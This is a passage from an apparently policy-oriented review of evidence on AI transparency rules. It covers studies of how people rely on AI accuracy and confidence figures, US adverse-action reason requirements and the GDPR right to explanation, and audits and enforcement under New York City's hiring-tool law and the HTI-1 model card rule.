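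When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Across those experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time. They lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, are old, so the exact gaps may differ for current chatbots.

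Someone who can't improve on a doubtful output may still be able to pass it to a person who can. An agency could send uncertain cases to its most experienced officials, or a doctor could order a second test. The participants in these experiments had to answer every question themselves, so the results probably understate how useful a confidence score could be in an organisation with other ways to check doubtful outputs.

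### Recruiters with better and worse systems

A high accuracy figure may also lead people to stop checking. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) starts with a mathematical model of this problem. A recruiter sees an AI's assessment of a candidate and can investigate further, which always reveals the right answer but takes effort C, measured on the same scale as the value of a correct decision. Investigating is worthwhile only if the chance that the AI is wrong about this candidate is at least C.

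Suppose C is 0.2 and the AI is equally likely to be wrong about every candidate. With a system that is 75% accurate, the chance of error is 0.25, so the recruiter investigates everyone and makes no mistakes. With a system that is 85% accurate, the chance is only 0.15, so she investigates nobody and is wrong 15% of the time, which is more often than with the less accurate system.

To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants to interview, based only on their mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so the right answers were known. Recruiters worked without AI or with a system that was 75%, 85% or almost 100% accurate, and those with AI knew its accuracy. The first 12 applications were practice. The table adds the estimated effect of each system to the average for recruiters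 without AI, and leaves out 19 people who failed an attention check.

| | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72% | 20 |
| 75% accurate AI | 75% | 30 |
| 85% accurate AI | 74% | 19 |
| Almost perfect AI | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 85% accurate system spent much less time on each application than those with the 75% accurate one, which supports the prediction about effort. But the two groups made almost the same share of correct decisions, and the small difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The finding that recruiters did worse with the better system comes from a second measure, a ten-point score that also counted their confidence in each decision. The groups differed by about 0.2 points on that score, at the edge of statistical significance.

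*Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) points out that recruiters with the 85% accurate system would have been right 85% of the time if they had copied it. Overriding it lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points, so too little reliance did more harm than too much. Collins concludes that firms should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one. That may be right for predicting a maths score, but most hiring decisions also involve qualities that no test has measured, and a rejected applicant may want reasons from a person who considered her case.

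The experiment also can't show the effect of publishing a high score, because the systems differed in quality as well as in stated accuracy. As Collins notes, recruiters also read that the better system had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some". A clearer test would give people identical recommendations and change only the number, as Yin and colleagues did.

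Even so, the results matter to anyone who buys a system based on its published accuracy. An employer comparing these two systems would expect its recruiters' decisions to be ten points more accurate with the better one, but they would have been no more accurate. Withholding the figure wouldn't solve this, since recruiters would then have to guess how far to trust the system. The employer would learn more from a trial that measured how accurate its recruiters' decisions were with each system.

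### People who overrate themselves

To use an accuracy figure well, people need to know how accurate they themselves are. A doctor who is right 70% of the time should usually defer to a system that is right 80% of the time, unless she has information it lacks. If she believes she is right 90% of the time, the 80% figure will seem like a reason to ignore the system.

In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) studied how people rely on AI systems with different stated accuracies. According to their published dataset (2025), participants decided on loan applications before and after seeing the AI's advice. Buijsman reports that participants' accuracy did not vary significantly with the AI's accuracy, and that they always did worse than the AI. Buijsman links this to people overestimating their own performance.

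In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people two sets of six logic questions, with advice from an AI that was right on four of the six in each set. Participants answered each question, saw the advice and could then change their answer. After each set, they estimated how many they had got right. Those who overestimated their score relied on the AI significantly less than others did.

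Between the two sets, half of the participants received a four-question tutorial that gave the correct answers and explained any mistakes. The tutorial made their estimates of their own ability more accurate. People who had overrated themselves then relied on the AI somewhat more appropriately. But people who had underrated themselves did worse, perhaps because they now thought they were better than the AI. The AI had been right on only two of the four tutorial questions, which may have encouraged this belief. Highlighting the passages that had most influenced the AI did not improve people's self-assessment or their reliance.

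Yin and colleagues suggest having people make some predictions on their own before using a model, so that they can compare its accuracy with theirs. A hospital could do this by having its doctors read the scans on which it tests a new tool. The tutorial's mixed results suggest using enough scans to judge both fairly, since a handful could easily make either the doctors or the tool look more accurate than they are.

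### Averages, probabilities and frequencies

For someone deciding a single case, a probability for that case is more useful than an average, if it is accurate. A poorly calibrated score could lead people to trust the system most when they should trust it least. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues note that few studies have examined how well-calibrated and miscalibrated scores affect people's decisions. A rule that required confidence scores would therefore also need to require evidence of calibration.

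The choice between percentages and frequencies matters most when people have to combine several figures. To find the chance that a patient flagged by the hospital's screening tool is ill, a doctor must combine the tool's sensitivity and specificity with how common the disease is. Few doctors will do this during an appointment. The statement "16 of 100 flagged patients are ill" gives the answer directly. This is a natural frequency, a count of actual cases within a defined group. Much of its advantage here comes from answering the doctor's question, which "15.5% of flagged patients are ill" would also do. A fair trial of the format would have to compare those two statements rather than a natural frequency with a sensitivity figure.

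Zhang and colleagues presented confidence as a number of times out of ten because earlier research had found that people understand frequencies better than probabilities. But everyone who saw confidence scores saw them in this form, so the experiment doesn't show whether percentages would have worked less well. Rounding to tenths also turns a confidence of 96% into "10 times out of 10", which reads as certainty. Counts out of 100 would avoid most of this problem.

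More detail can also make people less willing to use algorithmic advice. In an experiment by You and others, described by He and colleagues, this happened when people saw an adviser's past performance as a series of numbers instead of an average. The researchers attributed the effect to the extra mental effort. A busy nurse might therefore be better served by one well-chosen figure, with the details available to the hospital's statisticians.

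### Choosing a system

In 2020, *Misplaced Trust* observed that no study had conclusively shown whether information about a model's performance is useful, or to whom. Later experiments have mostly tested individuals working through a series of cases. But published metrics are also meant to guide procurement, where an organisation chooses one system for thousands of future cases. An average is much more useful for that choice than for a decision about one patient, so studies of individual tasks may underestimate the value of published metrics.

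Two studies that Yin and colleagues describe come closer to a buyer's decision. Kennedy and others showed people pairs of models for predicting reoffending and asked which they preferred. People generally paid most attention to the amount of training data, the source of the algorithm and the stated accuracy. They less often considered whether the training data were relevant, which a hospital would need to know before relying on an accuracy figure from elsewhere. Kay and others asked people whether classifiers in four imagined applications performed acceptably. Participants tended to give more weight to sensitivity than to positive predictive value, so buyers who do the same might accept a tool with many false alarms.

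Neither study put its participants in the position of a hospital or public agency buying a system. These buyers can ask a statistician to interpret the figures, demand a local trial and negotiate over price, but they may have to accept whichever product works with their existing software. To find out whether published metrics improve procurement, researchers would need to give the metrics to some purchasing teams and not others, then measure how well the chosen systems perform in use.

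## Laws that require explanations: what has been observed

Lenders in the United States have had to give refused applicants specific reasons since the 1970s. In the EU, people have had a right to information about automated decisions since 2018, although courts took until 2025 to settle what it covers. The American duty has become routine, and it seems to influence which models lenders choose. There is much less evidence that either right leads to better outcomes for applicants. Researchers have no obvious comparison group, because nearly everyone in the same position has the same right.

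### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 bans credit discrimination on grounds such as race, sex and marital status. In 1976, Congress added a duty for lenders to give reasons for unfavorable decisions. Under Regulation B, the rules that implement the Act, this duty covers refused applications, closed accounts, worse terms and refusals to raise a credit limit. A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the decision is unfavorable, the lender must also state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them.

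A lender must give the actual reasons for its decision, even if the applicant cannot see their relevance, as with "age of automobile". Writing that the applicant scored too low or fell short of the lender's internal standards is not enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no maximum number of reasons but advises that more than four are "not likely to be helpful".

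The interpretation describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a credit score. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or those on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants.

| | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
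| Income | 40 | 50 | 75 |
| Payment history | 50 | 75 | 65 |
| Length of employment | 20 | 38 | 30 |
| Recent credit applications | 30 | 38 | 50 |
| Total | 140 | 201 | 220 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the rejected applicant's largest gaps are in payment history (25 points) and length of employment (18). Compared with all applicants, they are in income (35) and recent credit applications (20). A lender that listed two reasons could therefore send her either pair and comply with the law, even though the pairs have no reasons in common. The first comparison is probably more useful to her because it shows where she differs from someone who got the loan.

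These methods assume a scorecard that gives separate points for each factor. A machine-learning model has no such points, so lenders typically use SHAP or LIME to rank the factors. For a simple scorecard, SHAP gives the same ranking as the comparison with all applicants if it also uses all applicants as its comparison group. For a more complex model, someone has to check that the ranking is accurate, and Regulation B does not specify a test for this.

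*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that the available tests can contradict each other. Suppose a model gives an applicant with a bankruptcy and a low income a 0.95 probability of refusal. With only the bankruptcy it would give 0.93, and with only the low income 0.92. The bankruptcy does well on the sufficiency test, which measures whether the stated reason would have been enough by itself, because the probability falls by only 0.02. It does badly on the comprehensiveness test, which measures how much the output changes without that reason, because the probability falls by only 0.03. An applicant who wants to know whether clearing the bankruptcy would get her the loan needs the comprehensiveness test.

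Shanklin and colleagues also examined a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing reasons with a version of SHAP. They found that the purpose and legal form of the notices justified some of the bank's choices but did not settle others. A regulator could therefore narrow the choice of test, but would still need some judgement to make it.

### The circular on opaque models

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (May 2022), the CFPB said that lenders must still give specific reasons when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. A lender may not use a model that prevents it from giving accurate reasons, and its failure to understand the model is no defence. A footnote added that lenders who rely on post hoc explanations must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

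CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with a 2023 circular on lenders' use of sample forms. The bureau withdrew 67 documents that day. According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), the bureau gave general reasons, such as a preference for issuing guidance only when it reduces the burden on companies, and did not criticise the circular's legal reasoning. The Act, Regulation B and the official interpretation did not change, so lenders must still give accurate reasons. A court may still find the circular's argument persuasive, but the bureau has said it will not prioritise enforcing its withdrawn guidance.

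This was the bureau's third position on AI in about five years. According to *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023), the bureau under the first Trump administration stressed Regulation B's flexibility and shielded a company from enforcement while the company experimented with new kinds of data. Under President Biden, the bureau emphasised discrimination and issued the circular. The duty to give reasons stayed the same throughout, so any change in lenders' behaviour over those years may reflect how strictly they expected the bureau to enforce it.

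A new version of Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* lists three major changes, none of them to the duty to give reasons. But one affects what applicants can do with those reasons, because under the new rule ECOA no longer covers disparate impact, which means harm to a protected group from a practice that is neutral on its face. The CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement, according to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). An applicant who learns that "length of residence" counted against her may suspect that this factor excludes recent immigrants. Her claim under federal credit law is now weaker unless she can show that the lender intended to discriminate, which a short list of reasons will rarely show.

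### Whether the notices help applicants

Congress expected the notices to educate applicants, help them correct mistakes and discourage discrimination. Collazo (2021), in *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, quotes Congress's prediction that the information would have "a pervasive and valuable educational benefit". O'Shaughnessy reports that some analysts disagree, arguing that consumers can rarely act on the notices or use them easily.

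Technical research supports part of that criticism. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) studies "reasons without recourse", factors that counted against an applicant but give her no way to change the result. In its simplest example, a model approves only people who are under 60 and have at least $60,000 in savings. If the model refuses a 65-year-old with less than $60,000 in savings, SHAP would attribute the refusal equally to her age and her savings. If the lender cites her savings and she builds them up to $60,000, the model will still refuse her because of her age.

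They propose ranking factors by a responsiveness score, which is the share of feasible changes to one factor that would lead to approval:

μⱼ(x) = Pr(f(x + a) = approval | a ∈ Aⱼ(x))

Here x is the applicant's data, f is the model, and Aⱼ(x) is the set of changes the applicant could make to factor j, including any side effects on other factors. Suppose a 24-year-old applicant has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve him with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor would always get him approved, so it scores 1. He can't change his age, so it scores 0.

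Cheon and colleagues also trained a common type of black-box model on a public credit dataset. For one refused person, the four factors with the highest SHAP scores were all useless to her because she could not change them or changing them would not help. Changing either of two other factors, her monthly income or whether she had multiple credit lines, could have led to approval. These results come from models and datasets, not from letters that lenders sent, so they don't show how often real applicants receive useless reasons.

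A reason that an applicant cannot act on can still serve the law's other purposes. An applicant who learns that her age counted against her can check whether the lender recorded it correctly, or ask a lawyer whether the lender was allowed to use it. Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding explanations from people who could do nothing to change their result, and alerting developers or regulators instead. An American lender could not withhold them under current law, because it must give every refused applicant its actual reasons. But it could also tell applicants which of those reasons they could act on.

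An accurate explanation can also mislead if it is incomplete. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested 20 language models on explaining denied requests, using 20,375 explanations of denials that had several causes. Whether the stated reasons were correct did not predict whether acting on them would succeed (AUC 0.49, no better than guessing). The share of all the reasons that the explanation covered predicted success much better (AUC 0.73). The advice to list no more than four reasons keeps letters readable, but an applicant with six problems could fix every one listed in her letter and be denied again.

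### Whether the duty changes what lenders build

The duty could also work before anyone applies, if lenders avoid factors and models they would be embarrassed or unable to explain. O'Shaughnessy quotes an officer at one lender who said the notices make developers ask themselves, "[a]re you comfortable telling the world that this is what you're relying on?" He concludes that the rules have strongly shaped lending algorithms. The rules make lenders more cautious, may lead them to prefer interpretable models, and have created a market for tools for complying with Regulation B.

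This is plausible, but lenders have other reasons for caution. The Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, encouraged banks to document their models, test them and have independent teams challenge them. O'Shaughnessy treats the guidance as a separate case study of how explanations can serve policy. A bank that chose a simple model may have done so to satisfy its supervisors, to make errors easier to find or to write better letters to applicants.

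American insurers offer a slightly better comparison, because the same company faces strict scrutiny for some decisions and little for others. O'Shaughnessy reports that insurers often have an incentive to use simpler models for closely scrutinised practices, while they use more complex ones for advertising or assigning staff to claims. This suggests that scrutiny can push companies towards models they can explain. But setting a premium and placing an advertisement are different tasks, and the scrutiny includes bans on certain data as well as demands for explanation.

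*AI Transparency in Practice* (Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky, 2023) reports a Mozilla Foundation survey of 52 people who worked on AI transparency and interviews with seven more. Of 12 motives, respondents cited legal compliance and audits least often, and debugging and improving accuracy most often. One interviewee said that management would enforce transparency only if it became mandatory. The survey took place before the EU adopted the AI Act, and its participants worked in many fields, most of which had no equivalent of Regulation B.

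The developers also had little faith in the tools that companies would use to comply. Of the 19 who answered a question about methods for interpreting a model's behaviour, none fully trusted the results, 12 distrusted them and seven were sceptical or unsure. Some interviewees recommended linear models instead. Nineteen volunteers are too few to represent the industry, but they had more experience with these tools than most developers. Their distrust is a reason for caution about any law that lets companies comply just by running such a tool.

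### The dispute over a European right to explanation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

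Articles 13 and 14 require a company to tell people about such automated decisions when it collects their data, either directly or from someone else. Article 15 lets people ask for the information later. Under all three articles, they should receive "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. The phrase "an explanation of the decision" appears only in Recital 71, which helps courts interpret the articles but creates no duty of its own.

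Nannini's *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* reviews the scholarly debate over whether these provisions add up to a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that no such right existed, because the binding articles did not include it and terms such as "solely" automated were vague. In their view, people had only a narrower right to be told that a system existed and how it worked in general. Under that reading, a bank could describe its scoring system in a leaflet and tell a refused applicant nothing about her own score.

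Selbst and Powles replied in the same year that "meaningful information" about the logic, together with the required safeguards, did create a right to explanation. They also suggested that a company could not lawfully use a system whose decisions it could not explain, a position close to the CFPB's in its 2022 circular. Kaminski proposed a layered reading, in which individuals get understandable information and regulators and outside experts get deeper access.

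### What the Court of Justice decided

The EU's Court of Justice first had to settle who makes an automated decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that banks used when deciding on loans. If only the bank's decision counted, SCHUFA could say it had merely supplied a number, and the bank could say its staff had decided. In December 2023 the Court ruled in case C-634/21 that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Nannini notes that such scoring is therefore unlawful unless an Article 22 exception applies and the required safeguards are in place.

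In case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The EU Court of Justice held in February 2025 that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people in her position a genuine right to an explanation. The explanation must be concise and understandable, and must describe the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result.

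Sending her the algorithm, a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The Court suggested that telling her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different might be enough. This is essentially a counterfactual explanation, which gives her more than an American notice would.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that the information was a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that makes this objection must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. A customer may therefore need a regulator or a judge to get an explanation for a €10 phone contract.

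The ruling largely answers the objection that the GDPR creates no right to explanation, but the limits in Article 22 still matter. A decision may not count as solely automated if an official genuinely considers the score alongside other evidence and often departs from it. The right in Article 86 of the AI Act does not have this limit, but it covers only certain high-risk uses.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, in a separate bill from the one that delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules. The amendments would reword Article 22 to clarify when companies may automate decisions, and would let companies refuse access requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. A broad reading of "abuse" could let companies refuse requests from workers or customers who are preparing for a legal dispute.

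### Using and enforcing the right

Court disputes over access requests have been one of the main ways to learn what a request can produce. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola went to court in the Netherlands after the companies gave them less information than they had asked for. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely sided with the drivers and ordered the companies to disclose more about several automated decisions. Nannini cites the case as an example of how hard access rights are to enforce in practice. The case shows that a request can work when an organised group has lawyers and can wait several years, but few people refused a loan will be in that position.

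Enforcement also varies between countries. Nannini's literature review finds that member states have adopted different exceptions and safeguards for automated decisions, and their regulators differ in funding and technical skill. A regulator without specialists may be able to check whether a company replied to a request on time, but not whether its explanation was true.

In *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, presented at the 2024 FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in computing, Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues tested whether a small team could write a clearer duty to explain in ten weeks. Each week for seven weeks, a sociology student drafted a policy on explanations, and a computer science student then tried to comply with it, using models for tasks such as detecting breast cancer and predicting loan defaults. The computer science student often also looked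 for loopholes by designing a bad explanation that met the policy's wording.

Precise rules about the form of explanations worked less well than a clear statement of their purpose. One draft limited explanations to three lines of 12-point type so that companies could not bury users in text. The engineers could not fit an adequate explanation within the limit, so the team dropped it. A requirement to report "confidence" failed because nobody could tell whether the term meant the model's confidence in its output, the reliability of the explanation or something else. Later drafts specified who should receive an explanation and what it was for, and required concrete examples of when not to rely on the tool.

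The team was better at recognising bad explanations than at defining good ones. In one test, the computer science student deliberately trained a biased sepsis model and explained that it gave heavy weight to age only for people over 50. The policy side sensed that something was wrong, and its questions helped expose the bias. A regulator might similarly reject evasive explanations without fully defining a good one. But people who know that a colleague may be trying to trick them are probably more alert than an official who has already read many reports that month.

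In the sixth week, the team realised that technical evidence such as a SHAP chart could not show whether a user understood an explanation. It concluded that developers would often have to test explanations on people. The seventh week's draft still did not require proof that explanations achieved their purpose. Nahar and colleagues were satisfied with several of the later drafts but recommended none of them for general use. They judged their own work, and no company that stood to profit from a loophole took part. The experiment therefore shows that a team can improve a policy quickly, but not that the result would survive enforcement.

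### Different audiences, newer duties

Some laws avoid having to explain a model to laypeople by giving information to experts. O'Shaughnessy describes a 2019 Idaho law on the tools that help judges decide whether to jail defendants before trial. The law opened all the documents, data and records behind these tools to public inspection and barred developers from claiming trade secrets. Its sponsor expected watchdogs to expose any bias. Defence lawyers and researchers can do far more with such records than with a list of reasons. However, it was unclear whether any Idaho county used a complex commercial tool when the law passed.

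A 2021 Colorado law requires insurers to explain to the state's insurance regulator how they use outside consumer data and predictive models. The regulator must keep these submissions confidential, so customers and journalists depend on the regulator to find problems. O'Shaughnessy doubts that it has enough staff to judge detailed technical explanations from hundreds of insurers. In its early work on the rules, the regulator focused on testing whether insurers' results differed by race, which requires measurements more than explanations.

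There is little evidence yet on newer duties. Friesen (2026) reported in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* that Canadian banks and insurers had less than a year left to prepare to show regulators how their AI makes decisions. The model risk guideline, E-23, takes effect in May 2027 and covers what institutions must be able to show their supervisor, not what they must tell customers they refuse. In 2024, Colorado legislators passed a broader AI law that included a duty to give people the principal reasons for adverse decisions in areas such as hiring and housing, but they postponed the law in 2025, before it had taken effect.

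### How to find out whether the right helps

Most of the evidence so far comes from interviews, court cases and tests on datasets. It can show how companies comply, where explanations fail and what lawyers can obtain. To estimate how much difference the right to an explanation makes, researchers need to compare people who receive explanations with similar people who do not.

In American business lending, Regulation B sets different notice rules for companies with annual revenues above and below $1 million. Smaller companies are entitled to more notice of their right to reasons, while larger ones generally have to ask for a written statement. Researchers could compare companies refused credit just below the threshold with those refused just above it, to see which were more likely to correct an error or get credit within a year. The comparison would work only with lenders that treat the two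 groups differently, since the official interpretation lets lenders give every company the fuller notice.

A lender could also run a randomised trial without denying anyone a right. Every refused applicant would receive accurate principal reasons, and half would also be told which changes would have led to approval. The lender would count how many people in each group disputed a mistake, applied again and succeeded. It would have to keep its model unchanged during the trial, or the advice could be out of date by the time an applicant followed it.

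## Rules that require published metrics: what has been observed

Rules that make organisations disclose figures about their AI systems are newer than rules on explanations. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to publish audits of their hiring tools. Since January 2025, the US government has required makers of certified health-record software to show users how its predictive tools perform, a requirement that ends on 28 December 2026. The New York audits show some disparities between racial groups. But most employers have published nothing, and outsiders can't tell how many of them broke the law. Research on these rules has not yet shown that anyone chose a better system because of a disclosed figure.

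### The impact ratio in New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 covers "automated employment decision tools", software that scores or sorts applicants for jobs or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants about the tool. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), the law was the first to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

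The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. Suppose a tool advances 500 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women. The selection rates are 50% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is:

30% / 50% = 0.6

When a tool gives each applicant a score instead of a yes or no, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Auditors calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

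US federal agencies have generally regarded a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not the legal definition of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

The impact ratio measures disparities between groups, not accuracy. An employer that chose applicants by lottery would have a ratio close to 1 for every large group, but would learn nothing about who could do the job. The New York audits show only disparities, whereas the registry that Grabowicz and colleagues propose would also show accuracy.

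### Why an employer's silence is hard to interpret

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for disclosures by 391 employers. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. The researchers then checked the results and wrote to the employers, ending up with 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had posted both. Most of the sample was companies that hire Cornell graduates, so disclosure may differ for other kinds of work.

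Eighteen of the 391 employers, about 5%, posted an audit. The compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of the 391 the law covers. It would be 100% if the law covers only those 18, and 9% if it covers 200.

The uncertainty comes from the city's definition of a covered tool. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, for example if one gives the score the most weight and the other weighs it equally with the interview. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, a freedom that *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls "unfettered discretion".

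An employer that publishes nothing may not use a hiring tool, or may use one that it believes the law doesn't cover. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have posted an audit that the students didn't find, or paid for one and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which researchers can count the employers that comply but not the ones that break the law. Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer in the study posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool wasn't covered.

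Employers also have a financial reason not to publish. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuous violation. A published ratio of 0.6 could attract federal investigators or help applicants sue, which might cost much more. In interviews for a companion study by Groves and colleagues, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

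In the reports Wright and colleagues collected, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Employers publishing mostly favourable audits would explain this, though the researchers could not prove that it was the reason.

### What the published audits measure

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. They found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier study, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and a single low one is enough to put it in the 53%. If each ratio independently had a 9 in 386 chance of being below 0.8, an audit with 30 ratios would have about an even chance of including at least one. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparisons involving race, either alone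 or combined with sex.

Many of the ratios are less certain than they look, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. Suppose the tool selected s of a group's n known applicants, and x further applicants did not state their group. If all x belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between:

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

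Suppose a tool advances 45 of 100 applicants who say they are Black, and the most-selected group has a rate of 50%. The published ratio is 0.9. If another 50 applicants left the question about race blank and all of them were Black, the tool advanced between 45 and 95 of 150 Black applicants, and the ratio could be anywhere from 0.6 to about 1.27.

On that assumption, 70% of the ratios for which the researchers could do the calculation might really be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

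The law also lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often excludes Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander and American Indian applicants. The exemption makes statistical sense because a ratio based on very few people is unreliable, but it leaves these applicants with no information about how the tool treats people like them.

An audit may not describe the employer that posts it. An auditor may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and Gerchick and colleagues think that reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably include results from the same analyses. But employers set their own cut-off scores, and the cut-off can determine whether a disparity appears. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 500 of each score above the median. The official impact ratio is 1. If one employer interviews only the top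 200, of whom 130 are men and 70 are women, the selection rates are 13% for men and 7% for women, a ratio of 0.54.

When there is too little data from real use of a tool, the auditor may use "test data", which the rules define only as data that did not come from such use. Auditors relied on test data for 16% of the reports. In at least one case, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores come out about equal for every large group, so the resulting ratio does not measure the tool's bias. The city's rules leave many such choices to auditors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

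Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year finding the reports. The city keeps no public collection, and some employers or auditors overwrote old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. The law requires an audit every year, but for 25 reports from 2023, the researchers found only 13 successors from 2024. A missing report doesn't necessarily mean an employer broke the law, because an employer that has stopped using a tool doesn't need to audit it again.

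### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller audited how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. The December 2025 audit called the enforcement system "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law.

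The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some concerning the auditor's independence or the data. The department had not followed its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

All 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, which researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. The city therefore did not check employers that had published no audit. If it only reviews published audits more strictly, the audits may improve, but publishing one will also become riskier.

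The city can learn about the silent employers only by asking them how they use hiring software. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to start such investigations, but the Comptroller concluded that it could. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm carries out these audits, report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and promised more thorough reviews. It declined to create a process for finding violations that no one has complained about, citing limited resources and saying it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That lack of evidence is weak reassurance, because most of the test complaints never reached the department.

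### Performance information in hospital software

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers publish each model with a model card, a short document that describes the model's intended use, how they tested it and how well it performs for different groups. Model cards were voluntary, but the US government later required something similar for certified health-record software, which hospitals use to qualify for some Medicare programmes.

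The rule, known as HTI-1, dates from January 2024. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that it requires developers to supply "source attributes" for the predictive tools that come with certified software, a duty the responsible agency calls the "AI model card" requirement. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes the 31 attributes, which include who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, how well it performs, and how the developer validated it and will monitor it. A hospital considering a sepsis model like Epic's could use this information to ask whether the developer tested the model in conditions like those on its own wards.

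One advantage of HTI-1 over the New York law is that a developer can't avoid it by saying the hospital gives the tool's score little weight. But developers have to show the attributes only to the software's users, so outside researchers can't collect and compare them as Gerchick and colleagues did with the hiring audits.

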